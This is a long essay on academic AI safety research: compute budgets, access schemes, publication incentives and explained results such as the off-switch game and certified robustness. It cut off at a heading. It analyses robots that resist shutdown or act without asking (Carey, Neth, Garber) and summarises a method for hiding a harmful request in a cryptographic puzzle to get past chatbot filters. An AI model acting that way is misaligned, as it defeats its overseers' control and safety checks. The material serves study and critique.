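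Interpretability researchers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which requires holding the whole model in the chips' memory. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. It fits on a 24 GB desktop chip that cost $1,300 in 2024, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). A model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 GB. Ten A100s, at 80 GB each, can't hold that, so in practice a lab needs two eight-chip machines at just under $200,000 each. The experiment may take only ten minutes, so almost all the cost is in getting the machines.

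Training a model from scratch is the only way to control everything it has read. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on each kind of chip, tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving settings, and worked out how long full training would take with the best one. With four chips, the results for three models from the Pythia family were:

| Parameters | RTX 3090 (desktop) | A100 (data centre) | H100 (newer data centre) |
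|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days |

They also give a rental price of about $650,000 for eight A100s reserved from Amazon for five years, or roughly $1.86 per chip per hour. At that rate, the smallest model would cost about $3,200 to train, and the largest, which needs 77 days on eight A100s, about $27,000. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered out texts on dangerous biology, were also that size. A fair comparison takes at least two models and the first attempt usually fails, so a sensible budget is several times the cost of one training run.

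### What academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no money for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their university's machines at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two to three days for a chip, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. The survey spread by word of mouth and on Twitter, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

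*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger study, found similar figures across 5,889 papers accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and the mean was 46 because a few papers used very large numbers. Only pre-training, the large first stage of training a model, clearly took more GPUs than other work.

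The figure of four GPUs is probably too low. Only about one paper in six stated a number. When Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of these researchers reported using more GPUs than the paper said and 15% reported using fewer. Some had not counted GPUs used for experiments that didn't make the final version. The figures also exclude projects that students dropped for lack of GPUs.

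Some evidence suggests that compute isn't the main problem. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about talent and data than about compute. The survey team told AIhub that academics with little compute had already chosen projects that don't need much, which explains why they weren't complaining. This is still a concern for safety research, where someone has to check whether a result from a small model holds in a large one. Researchers in industry can be short of chips too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his own teams want more GPUs.

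### Shared machines

In the United States, the first place to apply is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal scheme that has provided access to computers and model credits as a pilot since 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that NAIRR has supported about 900 teams and educators. Applicants must work at an eligible US-based organisation, but most of the machines are open to non-citizens. The scheme's priorities include interpretability, security and trust, which helps safety researchers.

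A newcomer should start with a small request for computing time from the NAIRR Pilot, which Dahan (2026) describes in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. Applicants fill in an online form, hear back within two weeks and, if approved, get up to three months on one machine. A full request is under three pages long. Reviewers meet about monthly, successful applicants hear within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. The researcher then has 12 months to use the time and must publish the results openly.

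The most common mistakes in compute requests include writing them like grant proposals and leaving out the calculation behind the amount requested. A student who wants to fine-tune 40 models could use a small allocation to time one. If it takes six hours on four GPUs, she needs 40 × 6 × 4 = 960 GPU-hours, plus some extra for failed runs.

The supply is modest. In January 2026 the federal machines had about 1,360 H100-generation chips, shared among all subjects from farming to cancer treatment, and Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their cloud contributions. In September the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent service. Small colleges may still struggle to benefit. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines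 from 2014 to 2023.

New York's Empire AI serves ten member universities and research institutes, and researchers get access through their own institution. UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*, for example, offers the Beta machine to staff and students whose projects involve responsible AI for the public good. Beta cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026, according to UBNow (2026). It has 288 chips, and Empire AI's *Who We Are* mentions more than 300 projects in the queue. A much larger machine should be ready by the end of 2027. Researchers in the state's new AI safety centre will share these machines with Empire AI's other users.

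In Britain, academics apply to UKRI for time on national machines such as the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Small requests generally get a quicker answer than large ones.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has run a cluster of 256 A100s that safety researchers can use for free. Applicants don't have to compete with researchers in other fields, such as climate science. But the cluster depends on one organisation's donors, so a professor should check that it is taking new users before planning a student's thesis around it.

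The National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern, lets interpretability researchers study large open-weight models that need more memory than their own computers have. It keeps the models loaded on shared machines, including DeltaAI, a University of Illinois supercomputer named in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. A researcher writes a short program on her laptop and submits it. The program might run a loan application through the model, change the activations at one layer to hide the applicant's postcode, and report whether the decision changes. Because many people share each loaded model, a researcher doesn't have to buy $400,000 worth of machines to run a ten-minute experiment. The service can only offer models whose weights are available.

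### Credits from companies

AI companies also give researchers credits for prompting their models. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000, enough for about 540 runs at the Princeton price. Anthropic has a similar programme that favours safety work.

Researchers who win an award can't always use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes for academics in September 2026 and found that six didn't state how long access would last. Lavinda also followed one of her own awards, a shared workspace for 25 people. Her university required a review even for free AI tools, so she requested one. She received an automatic ticket but still had no decision 18 days later. This is a single case, but asking the IT office before applying takes little effort.

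### What Nvidia's pledge would buy

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million to British research over five years, or $50 million a year. At Amazon's 2024 price of $1.86 an hour for an A100, an old chip, that would pay for about 27 million chip-hours a year, or roughly 3,100 chips running day and night. At $4 an hour for a newer chip, it would pay for about 1,400, each doing considerably more work.

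Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. An H100 was a little over twice as fast as an A100 in Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, so Meta's run would use up about two and a half years of the pledge. xAI was already training a model on 100,000 H100s in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and the largest runs have grown since.

But the pledge is a lot of compute for research on AI agents, and nobody plans to use it for a frontier model. It is about 13 times what BOLD, the Oxford-led national lab, has for each year of its first grant, and is enough to train about 1,800 models a year of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*.

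The gift's true value is uncertain because Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to provide the computing but hasn't chosen them or agreed prices. If it counts the gift at list price, researchers will get fewer hours than these sums suggest. Some of the work will use Nvidia's security software, so the company may benefit from the results. Most of the compute is for the wider research community, but the announcement doesn't include instructions for applying.

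### Access that money cannot buy

Whatever their budget, academics can't normally test a company's model before its release or see its training data. A few developers publish their data. Pythia's, for example, is public, so researchers can check whether it includes a particular text.

Companies can also withdraw a model or hide part of it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was removing Codex, a programming model that many papers relied on, though it later let researchers apply to keep using it. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its later reasoning models' reasoning, while He He's method for catching reward hacking needs the full text.

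Companies' terms of use generally forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce harmful material, but safety testers have to try both. The company can close a tester's account, and the tester may worry about a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 colleagues, including Percy Liang, Daniel Kang and Arvind Narayanan, proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, and could let universities or other outsiders decide who qualifies.

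One objection to the proposal is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Two safeguards partly address this: the protection covers only people who follow the rules for reporting flaws, and outside screening would stop some impostors, though not a patient one. The companies' promises are also voluntary. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own services.

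Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others argued the same year that serious auditors need to see inside a model as well as prompt it. Northeastern's service suggests how a company could allow this. The researcher would send a program, and the company would run it and return only the results. Activations can reveal something about how a model works, so a company would want to limit what it returns. Persuading a company to do this looks harder than solving the technical problem.

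### What stays out of reach

University groups can't study how a frontier model's tendencies form in training, because that would require a company's compute, data and records together. They also can't examine a closed model's internals without its owner's help. They can afford to test released models, alter open-weight models and read their activations, and they can afford to train small models if they are patient.

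It is harder to judge how far a result from a small model applies to a large one. Pythia helps with this too. It includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same texts in the same order, with 154 saved snapshots of each. A student can check whether an unwanted behaviour gets stronger with model size, and when in training it appears, without training a model herself. If it gets steadily stronger from the smallest model to the largest, she has some reason to expect it in a model a hundred times bigger, though she would still need someone inside a company to check.

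## Choosing problems under academic incentives

University groups leave many useful safety questions unstudied, even though these questions need neither a large computer nor a company's permission. For example, rerunning a published experiment on current models is inexpensive, but few students want to do it, and they have good reasons.

### What gets a student a job

Hiring committees look first at papers from the main conferences, especially those with the candidate as first author. In computing, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, and the last is the professor who runs the lab. Everyone in between gets much less credit. Two students who could do one ambitious project together therefore have a reason to do two smaller ones, so that each can be first author. A student who spends a year on software that the whole lab uses may be a middle author on six papers and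 first author on none.

Hiring committees also count papers. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), which covers the neighbouring field of software engineering, reports that a new PhD needs about ten good papers to get a good academic interview. Busy professors count papers because it is quicker than judging them. Tenure committees count them too, and a professor's total includes her students' papers.

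Peer reviewers mostly want something new. Suppose one student reruns a published defence against jailbreaks on five newer models, and another builds a new benchmark. If the defence still works, reviewers will probably tell the first student that this was already known. If it fails, they may say that nobody expected an old defence to last. The second student has a publishable result whatever the models score. In software engineering, according to *From Papers to Progress* (2026), replications and negative results are held to a higher standard than new techniques, and people who maintain shared tools may get no credit for that work when they are considered for promotion.

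Highly original work is risky too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals, and highly novel proposals got lower scores. The safest paper is therefore slightly new, perhaps one that changes a method and scores higher on a benchmark reviewers recognise. *Position* (2026) points out that when such a paper changes several things at once, it is hard to tell which change raised the benchmark score.

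Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Suppose a student can spend a year on either one excellent paper with a 60% chance of acceptance or three ordinary ones with a 40% chance each. If the decisions are independent, the three ordinary papers give a 78% chance of at least one acceptance.

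NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together have a major deadline about every four months, so a project that needs 14 months passes three of them with nothing to submit. Deadlines are useful because without them a student can keep running experiments for years, but they favour projects short enough to finish between one deadline and the next.

A professor can work around some of these incentives. She can make a replication the first step of a new project, so the student checks the old result and then builds on the same code. She can also hire an engineer to maintain the lab's tools, if a funder will pay. Some researchers disguise work that reviewers undervalue. One researcher interviewed for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) described hiding field work in a paper's "applications" section to improve its chances. A lab that has released five benchmarks and updated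 none of them is probably no longer trying to work around the incentives.

### From idea to publication

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots are better than skilled people at changing minds. The study is a good example to follow because its main stages have dates. The first and last durations in the table are estimates, and the last assumes that a journal takes as long as *Science* did with the team's earlier persuasion study.

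| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, ethics approval, chat software and a three-week contest to find good persuaders | Before mid-October 2025 | Perhaps 4 months |
| Four experiments | 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026 | 7 months |
| Final analysis and writing, up to the first public version | May to June 2026 | 1 month |
| Journal review | From June 2026 | About 5 months |

That comes to 17 months. The team also surveyed the participants again in September 2026 and added the results to the paper.

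NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. A student who has an idea in September and submits a paper on it the following May will present it 15 months after having the idea, if reviewers accept the paper the first time.

Models change much faster. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about fourfold between the persuasion study's first conversation and its first public version, and about 19-fold over the whole 17 months. These estimates rest largely on software tasks, so they don't mean chatbots became four times as persuasive.

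The delay harms some findings more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat people, and later models are unlikely to do worse. If the AI had lost, the result could have been out of date before anyone read it.

Careful work can be slow, as research on medical language models shows. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that, by the spring of 2026, studies were published an average of about 18 months after the release of the newest model they named. Randomised trials tested models about 14 months older than those in the reference group of studies, while preprints tested models about three months newer. Age alone doesn't make a result wrong, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out, but it becomes a problem when a paper about an old model draws conclusions about what AI can do now.

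### Counting safety papers

Defenders of university research often cite the number of papers it produces. To count papers from five companies and six American universities, Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", and added papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They filtered the results for words such as "risk", "bias" or "robustness", then had an OpenAI model decide which papers were about safety and reliability. This last step removed about two-thirds of the candidates.

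The universities lead by about two to one in the raw totals, but these give an institution full credit even if only one of a paper's ten authors works there. Strauss and colleagues therefore also divided each paper's credit among its authors, so that if two of four authors are from OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, the universities have 438 papers and the companies 255. Safety papers make up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

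Most of the companies' safety work is on alignment and on testing models, usually before release. They do much less on what happens afterwards. When credit for joint papers is split, companies published about 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical settings, while universities published 53 on each. The gap was much smaller on hallucinations and coding errors, with 24 company papers to 28 from universities, perhaps because paying customers complain about those problems. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either side on whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, and only four on moderation and filtering, which companies rely on every day.

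The counts for particular subjects are rough. To find medical papers, Strauss and colleagues searched for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so they could miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. They would also include a paper about summarising hospital notes, even if it had nothing to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical papers were about safety.

The total is also flawed because it leaves out Oxford, Mila and every nonprofit, and counts a month's work the same as a three-year project. One of OpenAI's most influential alignment papers, on training models to follow instructions, has about 13,000 citations, but the data include only an earlier version with none. The count is decent evidence that universities publish a lot of safety research, but it is very little help in judging whose research has made AI safer.

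### Where universities may have an edge

Theory is the most obvious choice for a university group, because a proof needs little computing and remains true when a company releases a new model. In 2025 Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and four colleagues, most of them at universities, studied the small, fast filters that companies put in front of chatbots to block dangerous requests. They used a cryptographic puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing time to solve. An attacker could lock a request for a nerve-agent recipe inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary message. The chatbot has time to solve it, but a filter that must run faster does not, so the filter can't tell the message from a harmless one.

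Ball and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no low-compute filter works. Their proof covers specially constructed models, so such filters may still stop most attacks on real chatbots, but a company can't assume that a good enough one exists. *Position* argues more broadly that theorems about idealised models rarely predict anything measurable in real ones.

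Universities also have ethics committees, colleagues in psychology, and experience running experiments on people. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Their partner was either an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

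The team helped the human side by recruiting 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, letting them choose the topics, paying them for about eight hours of preparation and offering prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap vanished only when the team made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

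In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p over the control, and the AI by about 21p. When the team surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the study is weak evidence of how voters respond when they are busy or trust the person texting them.

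A company could run the same experiment, but it would have to announce that its product changes political opinions better than a world-champion debater. Several experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research.

Independent checks of company claims are probably the strongest case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said their models do part of the work of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, tested this by giving AI agents the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling a chatbot's persona, and the other was about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each question. An author of each original paper then marked the result as a conference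 reviewer would.

The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on it. The agents' judgement was much worse. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests, answered criticism by adding caveats, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

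Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the core team disclose that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do this kind of research. A company can therefore reply that it has better evidence internally, and nobody outside can check. But Kirgis and colleagues published their reviews and released the logs for the persona question, so sceptics can look for mistakes.

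Researchers from other disciplines can offer warnings that computer scientists might not know about. In the 1970s, several research groups taught apes to sign and reported that they could form sentences. Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly copying his trainers. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, and colleagues compared that episode with research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They found similar weaknesses in the scheming research, such as reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and descriptions of what a model "wants".

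Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites their further worry that many of the scheming papers came from a small, close-knit group, most of whom already expected such behaviour. The comparison can't show that any particular result is wrong, but it gives reviewers good questions to ask about one.

Finally, some questions are not tied to a product. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

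Most papers don't report their test dates, so many of those dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The true gap may be a good deal smaller than the headline figure, though researchers who report dates may also choose better models. This research would be hard to sell, although AI companies benefit from it because it gives them a reason to dismiss published failures as out of date.

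### The case for frontier labs

These five examples give universities slightly too much credit. The studies of persuasion, research agents and scheming all have authors at the AI Security Institute, which also funded the persuasion study. Their main advantage was independence from AI companies, and a government institute or a nonprofit can offer that too.

Many people in the field think that frontier labs now do most safety research better than universities. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the work as moving to companies and to nonprofits with more resources than universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs one of those nonprofits, Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

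Citations support this view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' data. Across all generative AI research, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. Researchers are bound to cite the company whose model they use, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in quality, but the gap in citations is too large to dismiss.

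Companies also attract researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and those who join a frontier lab can see upcoming advances. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant thought academics were less aware of AI's progress than many politicians. More sceptical participants said that frontier labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors.

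AI companies clearly have the advantage in research that needs the newest model or twenty engineers, but they may not publish what they learn. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with the steep fall in Google DeepMind's published papers between 2023 and 2024.

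Companies also have less reason to look beyond the kind of model they already sell. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that this leaves the search for alternatives largely to universities, though it acknowledges that Bell Labs and DeepMind have at times given researchers the freedom to pursue them. A job at a frontier lab doesn't guarantee access to its best models. Some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

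A student choosing a project could ask what she would do if a frontier lab published the same result next month. If she would have to abandon the project, she is probably competing with people who have more computing power and earlier access to the models. If she could test the lab's result on other models and publish whatever she found, the project is much less risky, provided her professor is willing to defend a replication to reviewers.

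## Results from university labs

Many well-known safety papers have authors from several institutions, so deciding which results belong to a university takes some care. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Berkeley's paper on robots that let people switch them off, has four authors. Three list only Berkeley, and the fourth, Pieter Abbeel, lists Berkeley, OpenAI and a separate computer science institute. Counting each institution once would give OpenAI as much credit as Berkeley. If credit is divided equally among the authors, as Strauss and colleagues did in their count of safety papers, and Abbeel's share is then divided equally among his three affiliations, Berkeley gets 83% and OpenAI 8%.

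Dividing credit equally among authors is fairer, but it treats someone who ran every experiment the same as someone who commented on a draft. It is usually more useful to find out where the first author worked and whether the university could have done the project alone. The off-switch paper is a few pages of mathematics and probably needed nothing from OpenAI, but Roger Grosse's research on training data needed Anthropic's models. By this test, most of the results below are university work, though the attack on Go programs belongs partly to a nonprofit.

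### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

Berkeley's work on assistance games grew out of a method for inferring a person's goals by watching her, assuming she pursues them efficiently. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two problems with this method. A robot that watches someone make coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because she doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is. The paper's solution was the assistance game, in which the robot works to maximize the person's reward, so she has a reason to teach it.

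"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she makes two paperclips, the robot will probably conclude that she prefers them and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She therefore does better by acting slightly against her own preference to teach the robot.

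The off-switch game applies the same idea to a robot that is about to do something its owner may not like. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is trying to satisfy its owner, and is unsure what she wants, is in a different position. Suppose an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, but the robot doesn't. It has three options:

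- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and waits, she allows it when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is the robot's best choice because the human stops any harmful action, which replaces a loss with zero. The same argument works for any set of possible values, as long as the human always decides correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

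If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. That is more than the 2 points from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would wait only if her error rate was below 5%. In this example, the robot waits only when it thinks she is less likely than it is to be wrong.

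Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they studied a more realistic kind of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. They accept that a robot shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is useless.

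### Objections to the off-switch result

The most damaging objection is that the robot may be wrong about what it is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that makes the −50 look like +54. The risky action seems better to that robot whatever the person wants, so it ignores an order to shut down. The person loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she could gain in the other cases.

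Carey found that a separate mechanism that makes the robot obey shutdown orders without evaluating them can leave the human operator better off. But a robot that knows about the mechanism may avoid situations where it works. The Berkeley theorem assumes that the designers made no mistakes, even though an off switch is meant to guard against them.

A robot with no errors in its code may still doubt the signals it gets. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses Russell's example of a robot considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Alice's answer could be misleading because she misspoke, lied or was fooling herself, and if the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, the robot does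 better by booking without asking.

One reply is that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer is right not to defer. Neth accepts that this is rational from the robot's point of view, but whether the reason is good depends on the beliefs the designers gave it. Making the robot uncertain about human preferences was appealing because designers would no longer have to write those preferences down correctly. If they have to specify the right beliefs about those preferences instead, the problem is perhaps no easier.

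Other critics have questioned the original game's assumption that the person knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. Running the right code earns 3 or 5 points, running old code on the new system loses 1, and running new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. The two average at most 1 point if the assistant always asks before running the code, but 1.75 if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking.

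Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. This result, from Russell's own centre, is worrying because it suggests that better monitoring may not always help. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee safe shutdown in the Berkeley framework. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the robot knows everything the person has observed.

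Some researchers have looked for ways to make AI agents accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so has no reason to resist being stopped.

Researchers at Berkeley have made assistance games work at a much larger scale. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals, partly because planning under uncertainty takes so much computing. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. The assistant doesn't see the design, so it predicts what the person will do next and which blocks they want, then searches ahead for the most helpful move. A simulated builder completed about 71% of a house in 200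 actions when working alone, and about 80% in 158 actions with the assistant.

The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. That is close to the behaviour Russell wants, but the study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The study also depended on a good simulation of human builders, and simulating people who ask for medical or legal advice would be far harder.

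### Carnegie Mellon's guarantee for image classifiers

An attacker can usually change the label a classifier gives a photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences, but most have failed against stronger attacks. A proof that no such alteration changes the label would hold against stronger attacks too, but in 2019 exact proof methods such as Reluplex couldn't handle networks with more than about 100,000 units.

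In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used a method that adds random noise to a picture many times, runs each noisy copy through the classifier, and returns the most common answer. This doesn't require analysing the network. Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees, but the Carnegie Mellon team found the strongest guarantee possible without knowing more about the classifier. The team had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, where Zico Kolter also worked.

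Suppose the classifier labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who changes the picture also moves its cloud of noisy copies. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so many of the "cat" answers must survive. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case a change of size *d* reduces the share from *p* to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise, Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which requires *d* to be smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), the certified radius.

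If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies are classified as "cat", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A change of size 0.3 would leave at least 75% of the copies classified as "cat", and no change smaller than 0.64 could alter the answer. An attacker limited to a change of size 1.0 could brighten or darken 100 pixels by 25 steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method gave correct and certified answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy drops. To certify each picture, the team used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Classifying a picture without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

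Later researchers mostly improved the classifier. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Kolter and others used an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, which raised certified accuracy from 49% to 71%. Tom Goldstein and his colleagues at Maryland proved in 2020 that when an attacker may change every pixel, the largest change per pixel that smoothing can certify shrinks as images get larger.

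Robustness is harder still to certify for language, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) describes smoothing as a mainstream approach to certified robustness, but notes that with language models it tends to give loose guarantees and require a lot of computation. Certificates for small changes are also of limited use against someone who can rewrite a whole prompt.

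### A billion parameters without sampling

In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) at Carnegie Mellon introduced *LipNeXt*, a strong competitor to the university's own method. Its image classifiers have guarantees that don't depend on sampling, because the network is designed so that its output can never change by more than its input does. For example, if the score for "cat" is 0.8 above the point where the answer would flip, no change to the picture smaller than 0.8 can flip it.

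Each layer of such a network should preserve distances, as a rotation does. Ordinary training quickly destroys this property, and the usual ways of preserving it take so much extra computing that most earlier networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues changed the layers only by small rotations. Because each rotation was tiny, they could approximate it with a few multiplications and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

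A classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, which image networks normally do by taking weighted averages. Hu and colleagues proved that the standard operation of this kind preserves distances exactly only when it shifts the picture by some number of pixels, possibly reversing its sign, so they used shifts.

The resulting networks have one to two billion parameters, and their accuracy was still improving with size. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was up to 8% better than that of earlier networks of this kind. This is an important advance, because people had reasonably concluded from the earlier results that these guarantees couldn't hold for large networks. But the guarantees cover the same small changes to pictures as smoothing does, and nobody has yet built a chatbot this way.

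### Stanford's shortcut for learning from preferences

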